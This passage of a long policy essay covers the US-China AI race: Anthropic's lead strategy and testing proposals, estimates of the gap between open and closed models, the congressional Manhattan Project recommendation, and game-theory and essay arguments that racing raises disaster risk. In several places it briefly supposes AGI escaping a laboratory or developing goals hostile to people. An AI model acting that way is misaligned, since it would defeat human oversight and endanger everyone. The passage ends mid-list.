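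Anthropic also preferred to speak of an ongoing contest rather than a "race", because a race suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But if there is no finish line, it is hard to see why the lead in 2028 in particular should matter so much. The most likely reason is the one Amodei gave in 2025, that AI will start to build better AI and the leader may become impossible to catch, which would effectively be a finish line.

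Anthropic conceded that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety checks, and governments might hesitate to regulate "for fear of falling behind". It meant this as a reason to widen the democracies' lead. But an opponent of AI rules can accept the argument and conclude that, since the lead is narrow today, this is no time to regulate. Anthropic would reply that tighter chip controls are a better way to widen the lead than avoiding regulation. Scott Alexander's estimates support that reply, because they suggest chip sales affect the balance of computing power far more than safety laws do.

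Still, Anthropic made that misreading easy. Its three recommendations were to close the chip loopholes, stop distillation and promote exports of American AI. None was a safety rule for American developers, so a lobbyist could have quoted all three without having to omit an inconvenient condition.

### The rules that went with it

Anthropic at first mostly supported transparency laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 bill in Illinois. Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, the stricter California bill of 2024, because he feared that laws written before the risks were clear would impose pointless work and miss the real dangers. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and combine software flaws by itself. Amodei then concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were "clearly here" and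 that transparency was no longer enough.

He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as his pattern. A qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over the AI
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presented unacceptable risks. It could use this power only for those four dangers, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report serious incidents promptly. This goes well beyond the disclosures SB 53 requires.

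The same essay contains a new version of the entente. Much as in the 2024 version, members would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and defend each other. They would also coordinate their safety rules. The original plan mainly required a country to support the coalition in return for a share of the benefits, but the new one would also require it to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against its own government using it.

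### How large the lead is

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses this method to compare "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, with "closed" models, which stay on their developers' servers. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337 on a combined index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached that score 93 days earlier.

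The estimated gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October Epoch analysis that compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind in general capability at its release, by Raschka's method. But when the American and British governments tested its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

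The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may well be tuning their models, deliberately or not, to the tests they can see. The gap looks much smaller on an index that Willison (2026) cites in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on it in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, while the best models from OpenAI and Google scored 53.

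These figures compare open models with closed ones, which roughly matches a comparison of China with America because the leading closed models are American and the leading open ones are Chinese. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 interview, the think tank's Chris McGuire described Kimi K3 as the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. But America also has open models. The best, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, so China is about three months ahead among open models.

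The size of the gap also depends on which release date is used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, twelve days before it released the weights. Raschka uses the later date and gets a gap of 64 days at that point. Using the earlier date would make it 52. Some Chinese companies may also keep better models closed, and Anthropic thinks they increasingly do. American companies certainly have unreleased models, so the real gap between the countries could be wider or narrower than any of these numbers.

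America seems to have led by three to seven months in late 2026, depending on the task, while Anthropic wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months. It isn't clear that the lead is growing. On Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Three releases are weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic can argue that Washington has yet to close the loopholes. But China's best open models have stayed close through several years of chip controls, which fits Abiri's view that AI capabilities spread within months whatever governments do.

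The size of the lead hardly matters for some dangers. In November Bogaart and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test, for about $1,000 each. Closed American models could presumably have done this sooner, but people with out-of-date browsers are still at risk because criminals can download GLM-5.3 and remove whatever safeguards it has.

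### Whether it would last, and who would spend it

In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, Amodei writes that chip controls can't hold China back for more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips. That is far short of an "eternal 1991", but he thinks the critical period for building powerful AI will very likely fall within those years, so a temporary lead would be enough. If powerful AI takes until the late 2030s, the lead may be gone before it matters. Amodei says he would oppose selling chips to China even then, since China is determined to build its own industry anyway and American chips would only help it in the meantime. That is a sensible defence of the controls, but not of the larger plan, which needs democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives.

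It is even less certain that anyone would use the lead for safety. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said how many months of it should go to safety work. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the lead is 12 to 24 months and "growing". The lead could grow even with some extra caution if China had slowed down enough, but Anthropic describes at length what America does with its advantage and never mentions a laboratory delaying a model to study it.

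Amodei's best answer is mandatory testing, which would make some delay compulsory. But the power he proposes covers releasing a model, not training the next one. A company waiting for permission to sell a model could still use it internally to build its successor, and Amodei expects the fastest progress to come from that kind of use. He accepts that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, but doesn't want to write rules for dangers that aren't yet clear.

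Anthropic's remark about governments that fear falling behind implies that a bigger lead would make Washington more willing to regulate, but Amodei's own account of American politics suggests otherwise. In January he complained that policymakers had largely rejected both chip controls and modest regulation, and he blamed the trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI. A two-year lead over China would not remove that motive. However, he never suggested waiting for the lead before passing rules, and by June he thought that Mythos Preview and a public backlash had made policymakers more open to both chip controls and regulation.

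### What Anthropic stands to gain

Much of this programme would be good for Anthropic's business. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison, and scores nearly as well on at least one index. Chip controls make it harder for Moonshot to train and run such models. A crackdown on distillation would protect Anthropic's product from imitation, and a campaign to get the world using American AI would bring it customers. The military side of the entente also needs suppliers, and Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to The Decoder, which also reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, told him that a cynic would call the company's safety mission marketing.

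Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls doesn't weaken the case for them, but it is a reason to check the claims about things only Anthropic is in a position to know, such as how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation. OpenAI and Google have also condemned distillation, but they have the same interest.

The domestic rules are harder to explain as self-interest. Mandatory testing could keep Anthropic's most profitable model off the market, and Amodei lists companies like his own among the dangers the public should watch. The laws he has supported, SB 53 and RAISE, do not shut out start-ups, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But they do bind Anthropic's large competitors. Anthropic has had a safety policy since 2023, so a law requiring one would impose costs on OpenAI, Google and xAI that Anthropic has already taken on.

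## The congressional commission's Manhattan Project recommendation, November 2024

A month after Amodei proposed that democracies hold the lead in AI, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that the American government race to build AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect national security. Its twelve members hold hearings, receive intelligence briefings and write recommendations, which Congress is free to ignore. They can't spend public money or make rules.

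The USCC published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on November 19. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress set up and fund a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The first would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund them. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its customer before recovering the cost. A longer contract reduces that risk.

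The second would have the secretary of defense give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the highest priority in the Pentagon's system for getting scarce supplies, and manufacturers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others. If a maker of chips or electrical transformers had a two-year waiting list, the AGI project would go to the front of it.

All twelve members voted to approve the report. They voted on the whole document, which also covers Taiwan, the Middle East and unsafe consumer goods, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each member supported the AGI recommendation.

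The recommendation contains no safety condition. According to the LessWrong discussion *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), a reader searched the full report for "alignment" and found no use of the word in the AI sense. The recommendation leaves out all three of Aschenbrenner's conditions (secure labs, alignment work and an eventual offer to China). The lack of a security requirement is the strangest of these omissions because the plan is meant to get ahead of China.

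### The evidence that China was racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

The chapter on emerging technologies doesn't support Helberg either. The USCC judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that America and its partners had the advantage in advanced chips. It found that China was progressing quickly and wanted to become a world leader in science and technology, but that doesn't necessarily mean China was trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

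Lovely also pointed to China's 2017 AI plan, which aimed for a domestic AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030. That would be a large industry, but far smaller than anyone would expect if AGI were transforming the economy. He noticed that the commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and mistakenly described OpenAI as a model. The commission's definition of AGI was muddled because it covered systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, but also required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first condition but not the second, so it isn't clear when the project would have succeeded.

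Lovely compared all this to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a huge military build-up. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles when America had dozens.

Some readers who shared Lovely's alarm thought he had argued badly. One objected that a plan from 2017 was weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, after ChatGPT had changed nearly everyone's expectations, and that mistakes about product names don't matter much if AGI really is close. The same reader doubted that China was racing yet but thought an American race might persuade it to start. Lovely replied that a commission of this kind had looked for signs that China was racing and found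 none, which was itself fairly good evidence that it wasn't.

That reply is incomplete, because the commissioners also received classified briefings and put some of what they learned in a secret annex, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish. An interview that another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, gave to Axios in February 2025 makes this seem unlikely. Kuiken recalled telling his colleagues that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China was, and that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. He would have had little need to argue this if he had secret proof of a Chinese AGI programme.

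Kuiken's assumption is defensible as worst-case planning, since by the time proof arrives it may be too late to respond. But nothing could count against it, because it implies that America should race even if China seems not to be racing, in case China is hiding something.

The missile gap shows how an unsupported claim can drive policy, but that dispute was easier to settle than the one about AGI. Nobody doubted that the Soviets wanted missiles, and American intelligence could eventually count them. The AGI dispute is largely about what Chinese leaders intend, and they can change their minds.

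### China's aims by late 2026

Specialists now know more about this, and much of the disagreement goes away once China's government is separated from its AI companies.

The Chinese government mostly wants AI to be widely used. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), one of the clearest accounts of this, comes from the commission's own staff. It says the Chinese term often translated as "AGI" means something looser, "general AI", which can do many kinds of work but need not rival the human mind. Beijing wants it for goals such as raising factory productivity. The "AI+" initiative of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in industry, science and public services.

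Luong cites estimates that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on capital investments in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was as high as $98 billion. This gap also suggests that China lacks interest in AGI, but doesn't prove it, because export controls limit the chips China can buy. Luong leaves open whether Beijing prefers its strategy or adopted it because of the chip shortage.

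Several other accounts agree about the government. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a shared race to AGI powerful but misleading. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) says Chinese officials care most about spreading AI through the economy in a form they can monitor and steer. They also want to write the international rules for AI, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

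The companies are more ambitious. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* found less talk of AGI in China than in America, but named DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which Liang was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also says AGI is its goal, and that other labs talk about self-improving AI on earnings calls. Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking Chinese firms are more serious about this than most people believe.

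He may not be an outlier for long. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up on self-improving AI. By November, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Experts used to insist that neither China's government nor its labs were seriously pursuing AGI, but Thompson writes that they are becoming less certain.

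Even Chinese companies may not be in the race Americans have in mind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to develop slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect software that suddenly starts to improve itself. Qian suspects that each side imagines a future that suits its own strengths, which are factories in China and chips in America.

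The views of the Communist Party's top leaders are harder to determine. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that China's leaders, unlike many Americans, don't interpret each new development as a step towards AGI. But in mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and it may represent only the journal's own view. Still, it is now harder to claim that nobody near the leadership has thought about superintelligence, though having thought about it, the government might want either restraint or to build it first.

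So Helberg's claim had little public support in 2024. Two years later, it fairly describes several leading Chinese companies, which have much less computing power than their American rivals. None of these specialists describes a state project like the one the commission wanted for America.

### Where the idea came from

Kuiken told Axios that he proposed the AGI project to the other commissioners. Helberg had been making a broader version of the race argument since at least February 1, 2024, when he and Michael Wessel chaired a hearing on emerging technologies.

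In his opening statement in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), Helberg called AI "a factory for intelligence" and argued that America could not settle for being level with China. China has about four times as many people, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, its economy could be four times as large and its military perhaps four times as strong. "Parity means the West is losing", he concluded, and he wanted "technology dominance" to guide American policy. His case for a permanent lead in technology generally doesn't depend on AGI or on any idea from AI safety, and he made it four months before Aschenbrenner's essay came out.

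No AI lab testified that day. Of the nine witnesses on USCC's agenda, two were analysts from RAND, two were from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and one was from the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. The others came from a law firm, a cybersecurity company, a commission on biotechnology and Govini, a defence software company. CSET's funding linked it to the safety community, but its analysts were there to discuss Chinese technology products in America and China's commercial progress. One of them, Ngor Luong, later joined USCC's staff and wrote *Two Loops*.

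Aschenbrenner could have influenced the recommendation, since his essay appeared in June and the commission's report was current as of October 11. Both the essay and the recommendation call for a national effort aimed specifically at AGI, which is more distinctive than wanting to beat China. But the recommendation doesn't mention him, and neither did Kuiken in the interview Axios published. People in Silicon Valley had also been making the Manhattan Project comparison for years by then.

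The two proposals also differ in substance. Aschenbrenner imagined a few hundred researchers at a secure site under government command, while Kuiken imagined contracts with AI companies. Kuiken told Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also been contracts with industry, which is partly right. DuPont and Union Carbide ran some of the biggest plants for the atomic bomb, but the Army owned those plants, directed the whole effort and decided who could know what. The commission adopted the project's name and urgency without asking for that degree of control. It may have taken the idea from Aschenbrenner and dropped his conditions, or it may never have had them in mind.

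### The argument over responsibility

People in AI safety soon suspected that they had helped cause the commission's recommendation. They argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the field's money and staff.

One distraught commenter there wrote that an arms race was about the least safe way to approach AGI, and that the community had contributed to one by being careless and self-important. The commenter said that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, and that he probably wouldn't have written it without the movement's ideas and the people in it who mentored him.

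Another commenter disliked the recommendation just as much but felt no responsibility for it. Nobody had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on the contest with China, and most people in the movement opposed a conflict between great powers. The commenter accepted that the movement had shaped Aschenbrenner but didn't think this put it at fault. His mentors surely hadn't been hoping for an arms race. The physicists of the 1930s had made nuclear weapons possible, but it is unclear whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented the bomb.

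A third participant had less sympathy for either, and argued that the AI safety movement had always told people that superintelligence was close and immensely powerful, so it shouldn't be surprised that some of them decided to build it first. Someone asked in reply whether the alternative was to lie. Many safety researchers had kept quiet about how powerful AI might become, but this person thought their silence hadn't helped, because people would notice anyway once it started to happen.

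Commenters then argued about export controls, which many safety-minded people in Washington had supported. One called them a declaration of hostility that pushes the US and Chinese economies apart and makes an arms race more attractive to both countries. Another thought that claim was too strong but agreed that working on the controls had been a mistake.

Much of this assumes that Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission, which nobody has shown. Helberg didn't need it to want dominance. A stronger case for the movement's influence is that it helped make AGI a respectable subject for a commission, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been announcing AGI as their goal for years. The evidence of influence is firmer on export controls, since people with safety backgrounds helped shape the 2022 rules. But a person can support chip controls without wanting to race. Amodei, for example,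 later argued for them as a way to buy time.

### What happened next

Congress has not created the programme. When Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, spoke to Axios in February 2025, they were still circulating the report among lawmakers, who were busy with the budget. Meanwhile, safety researchers published detailed arguments against such a project in papers including *The Manhattan Trap* and *Superintelligence Strategy*.

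A year later, the AGI project was not among the ten recommendations that the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) presented as most important. One of those ten, on competition in advanced technology, is classified. Helberg had left the commission by then, though Kuiken remained. On AI, the commission concentrated on chips. It wanted the government to require tracking technology in the most advanced chips and to stop companies from selling chips above a certain level of performance to China. Chinese customers could still rent time on those chips through the cloud, but providers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use.

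The commission then extended the race language to quantum computing. It proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and stated that it "presumes that China is actively racing" to build a quantum computer able to break codes and is probably hiding its best work. Kuiken had reasoned the same way about AI, but this time the commissioners told readers they were presuming it.

Members of the commission visited Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in July 2026, the first such trip since 2019, according to Li's *US congressional group plans annual visits to China after trade trip* (2026). The commission had therefore gone five years without a fact-finding visit when it recommended the AGI project. Its latest report, from November 2026, contains 30 recommendations and concentrates on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

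President Trump used the Manhattan Project comparison in an executive order he signed on November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order describes America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order differs quite a lot from what the commission had recommended. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models into one platform for researchers. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The order never mentions AGI. It provides no money, and makes the work depend on funds that Congress has approved.

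Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, connects the order to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had promised to build the world's largest scientific datasets for AI. The plan is a more likely origin for the order than the commission's report. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that members of the administration also compared the mission to the Apollo programme. By this point, comparing something to the Manhattan Project seems to have been mainly a way to say it was big and important.

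### Industrial policy and the case against rules

The commission's AGI recommendation is industrial policy, in which the government uses its money and purchasing power to build up a chosen industry. It would give AI companies a guaranteed customer and first claim on scarce parts. It wouldn't repeal any regulation or override any state law, so Congress could adopt it in full and still pass strict safety laws.

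The recommendation could even have made safety rules easier to impose. A participant in the LessWrong discussion expected large government contracts to make up so much of the top labs' revenue that the result would amount to "soft nationalization". A customer that important can insist on testing, security and access for inspectors without a new law. The recommendation would also permit a worse outcome that the same person described, in which officials choose one lab for political reasons, give it a fortune under a vague contract and barely supervise it.

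Opponents of AI rules could still use the recommendation to support their case. A bipartisan body had unanimously endorsed a report whose first recommendation made winning a race to AGI a national goal. The only standard it set for the work was "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". By that standard, a law that delays a model by three months sets back that goal, and any harm the delay prevents doesn't count. Companies working on a national defence priority could also complain that a state legislature was obstructing the federal government.

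The commissioners did not draw these conclusions themselves, but they did little to discourage them. When Axios asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken said he "would rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. He added that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront. His answer explains why he would prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but Axios had asked about an AGI that nobody controls.

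Axios also asked whether a race to AGI called for stronger regulation. Schriver didn't think the administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, and its light touch hadn't worried him so far. He said he would be more concerned if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". When Trump signed the Genesis order nine months later, the technology industry was preparing for another executive order that would seek to limit state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*.

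## Safety researchers who argued that racing makes AI more dangerous

Eleven years before the congressional commission recommended a race to AGI, three researchers at the University of Oxford worked out how such a race could end in disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each tempted to save time by skimping on safety. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and people on both sides of the argument over China can find support in it.

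### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers each know how skilled the other is, and the better one leads by a gap *d*. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

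Each developer values a disaster at 0, a safe AI of its own at 1, and a safe AI built by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. If it chooses safety *s*, the trailing developer has two options. It can stay behind, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is then worth 1 − *e*. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which makes up for the gap in skill, and win. That is worth about *s* − *d*, the chance that its own AI works. It will stay behind as long as

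*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

If the leader sets its safety above *d*/*e*, the rival overtakes it, and setting it lower than *d*/*e* adds risk without any benefit. The leader therefore chooses *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. With a gap (*d*) of 0.2 and enmity (*e*) of 0.4, safety is 0.5. If enmity doubles to 0.8, safety falls to 0.25. The table gives the chance of disaster for these cases and a few others.

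| Gap in skill | Enmity 0.4 | Enmity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 50% |

A bigger lead makes disaster less likely, as Aschenbrenner and Amodei would expect, and greater enmity makes it more likely, as their critics fear. The chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of enmity to lead. If chip controls and a military build-up widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to about 63%.

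Enmity in this model measures how bad a developer thinks its rival's victory would be, and only the trailing developer's estimate affects the result. If America leads, how careful it can be therefore depends on what China expects from an American victory. A plan for an "eternal 1991" makes that expectation worse, while a believable promise to share the benefits improves it and so lets America be more careful, as a longer lead would.

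The model doesn't include a government, but a participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* suggested adding a regulator. Suppose the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5 by itself, and a law binds only the leader. A law that requires 0.5 or less changes nothing. If it requires 0.6, the rival drops to just under 0.4 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%. This is the kind of outcome the industry warns about with China. But if the law requires total safety, the rival can win by dropping to just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to about 20%. So a strict rule on one side can make the world safer even if that side loses the race. Real state laws are probably too light to have either effect, since by Scott Alexander's figures they barely reduce America's advantage in computing power.

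Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and how much the teams know. If skill varies at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, have a 50% chance of disaster. If they know everything about each other, the chance is 67%. With five teams, the chances are 80% and 83%. Merging teams therefore usually helps, which supports Aschenbrenner's wish to combine the American labs.

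Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut corners. By this logic, people who publish careful estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models may be doing some harm. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, so it could also make an agreement harder to reach.

The model leaves out a lot. Each team makes one choice, the winner takes everything, and nobody steals, fights or signs a treaty. Precautions in the model always slow a team down, though the LessWrong participants pointed out that an AI may need some kinds of safety just to work in the real world. An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, argues that the race has no finish line, as Anthropic also did, and adds that rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If that's right, the real race lacks the final prize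 that makes teams in the model so reckless.

### The danger of calling it a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), both at Cambridge, considered the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race. Rhetoric matters because a country's fear of its rival's victory depends partly on what it hears the rival say. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that countries would be more likely to come into conflict. They also asked what AI researchers could do about these dangers, and looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage countries to collaborate. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier thanked Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for his help with the 2013 model.

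*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a major conference on AI ethics, so the warning was not obscure when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays six years later.

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which has since appeared in an academic book, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The fiction in the title is that America and China are racing for a decisive advantage over each other. He thinks it is dangerous because it misrepresents what China is doing and because American leaders who believe it could cause such a race.

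Transformer's history of the race argument supports him, but it isn't independent evidence, because its author based much of it on a paper they co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's editor.

By late 2026 several leading Chinese companies were openly trying to build AGI. American talk of a race may have helped bring this about, or the story may have been partly true from the start. It is hard to tell, because Chinese engineers could see what ChatGPT did regardless of what American speeches said. It is also unclear how a worried official should apply Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice. An official who has good evidence of a Chinese programme can't make it go away by not mentioning it. The advice is more useful to someone who, like the commissioner Jacob Helberg, has little public evidence to go on.

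### Tegmark's suicide race

In the 2013 model, a developer that gives up enough speed can make its AI completely safe. In *The Hopium Wars*, an October 2024 essay replying to Amodei's entente strategy, the physicist Max Tegmark denied that anyone knew how to do this for AGI. He took Amodei's phrase "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI.

Tegmark called the race to build AGI a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which he wrote that the winner ends up better off than the loser. He expected AGI to arrive before anyone had worked out how to control it or give it goals that people could live with. If he was right, it would make no difference to America whether it or China built AGI first, because neither country could control the result.

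His evidence was mostly his own judgement of the field, in which his MIT group had worked since 2017. He thought most alignment research taught models not to say bad things rather than not to want them. He expected the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other systems, and considered research on controlling such combinations extremely primitive. He also complained that the leading companies spent far less on control than on capability.

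Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argued that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because if it lost the race it would want the winner to use the plan. The argument is clever, but it overlooks that a real plan might be risky to publish. One person who took up the challenge had held back a detailed plan because explaining how to align an AI agent also meant explaining how to build one.

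Tegmark proposed to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, his term for AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set binding safety standards for it, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. A company would have to show with numbers that its product was safe. He gave the examples of jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and nuclear reactors, which must have less than a 0.0001% chance of melting down in a year. AGI would stay off the market until someone could offer a comparable guarantee, and the standards would cover developing it as well as selling it because the risk was so high.

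Amodei made the same comparison with aircraft when he proposed mandatory testing in 2026, but the only power he would have given the government was to block a model's release. Tegmark's plan was much stricter, and he thought America should adopt it whatever China did.

He also suspected that companies might use the China argument to protect their profits. He noted that industries from tobacco to oil had produced "creative anti-regulation arguments" for this purpose, and he left open whether the case for scaling quickly was another, though he offered no evidence that it was.

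### Replies to Tegmark

Several readers of *The Hopium Wars* pointed out that Tegmark had defined tool AI as AI that people can control, so recommending it amounted to recommending that companies build AI safely. AlphaFold is clearly controllable because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. General assistants are far more popular and much harder to classify. One commenter asked whether o1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, would be legal.

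Tegmark answered that companies should have to prove their products safe, just as drug makers do. But no one knows how to calculate a failure rate for a general assistant, so his rule might have banned most of what AI companies sell. Such a ban would block more useful work now than in 2024, because AI agents have since taken on longer and harder tasks. Tegmark's claim that AGI would add little to what tools could already do also looks weaker given their progress.

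Another commenter thought that racing could still make sense for a country that believed AGI might well destroy it. That depends on how likely people are to lose control, how bad a controlled Chinese AGI would be, and whether China would hold back if America did. If China is certain to go ahead, America may as well try to build AGI first, even if the odds are terrible. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a 2025 post, observes that people who favour racing commonly assume China would race whatever America did, and so dismiss diplomacy without trying it.

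A third reader compared the risk of extinction with the risk of permanent dictatorship. The reader guessed that Amodei put the risk of extinction at 5% to 25% and the risk of permanent dictatorship, if nobody intervened, at 50% to 75%. Someone who believed those odds would sensibly accept some risk of losing control of AI in order to beat China. But someone else pointed out that the two estimates are connected. A dictator can't use AGI to rule forever unless they can control it, so anyone who thinks control is unlikely will also think permanent dictatorship is unlikely. The two camps might agree about how dangerous the Chinese government is and disagree only about whether AGI can be controlled.

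The most uncomfortable reply came from a commenter who imagined a developer confident that it could build AGI in its own laboratory, study it in isolation and decide later whether to release it. The commenter argued that telling this developer AGI is terribly dangerous would make it hurry, because it would want to know what its enemies were about to have. Tegmark's warning would discourage it only if it believed the AGI could escape from the laboratory.

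### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark's case depends on convincing people that AGI will be uncontrollable. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control. Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Futerman was at Oxford. They argue that if what people like Aschenbrenner believe is true, a race is self-defeating.

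They identify two beliefs. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. If it wouldn't, losing the race would be bearable. The second is that governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first. China wouldn't be racing if its government didn't think this way.

But if both are true, a Chinese government that sees America approaching superintelligence is facing the loss of its nuclear deterrent, and has every reason to attack before the project is finished. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope to keep the war limited. America could avoid this danger in only three ways:

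- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing either.
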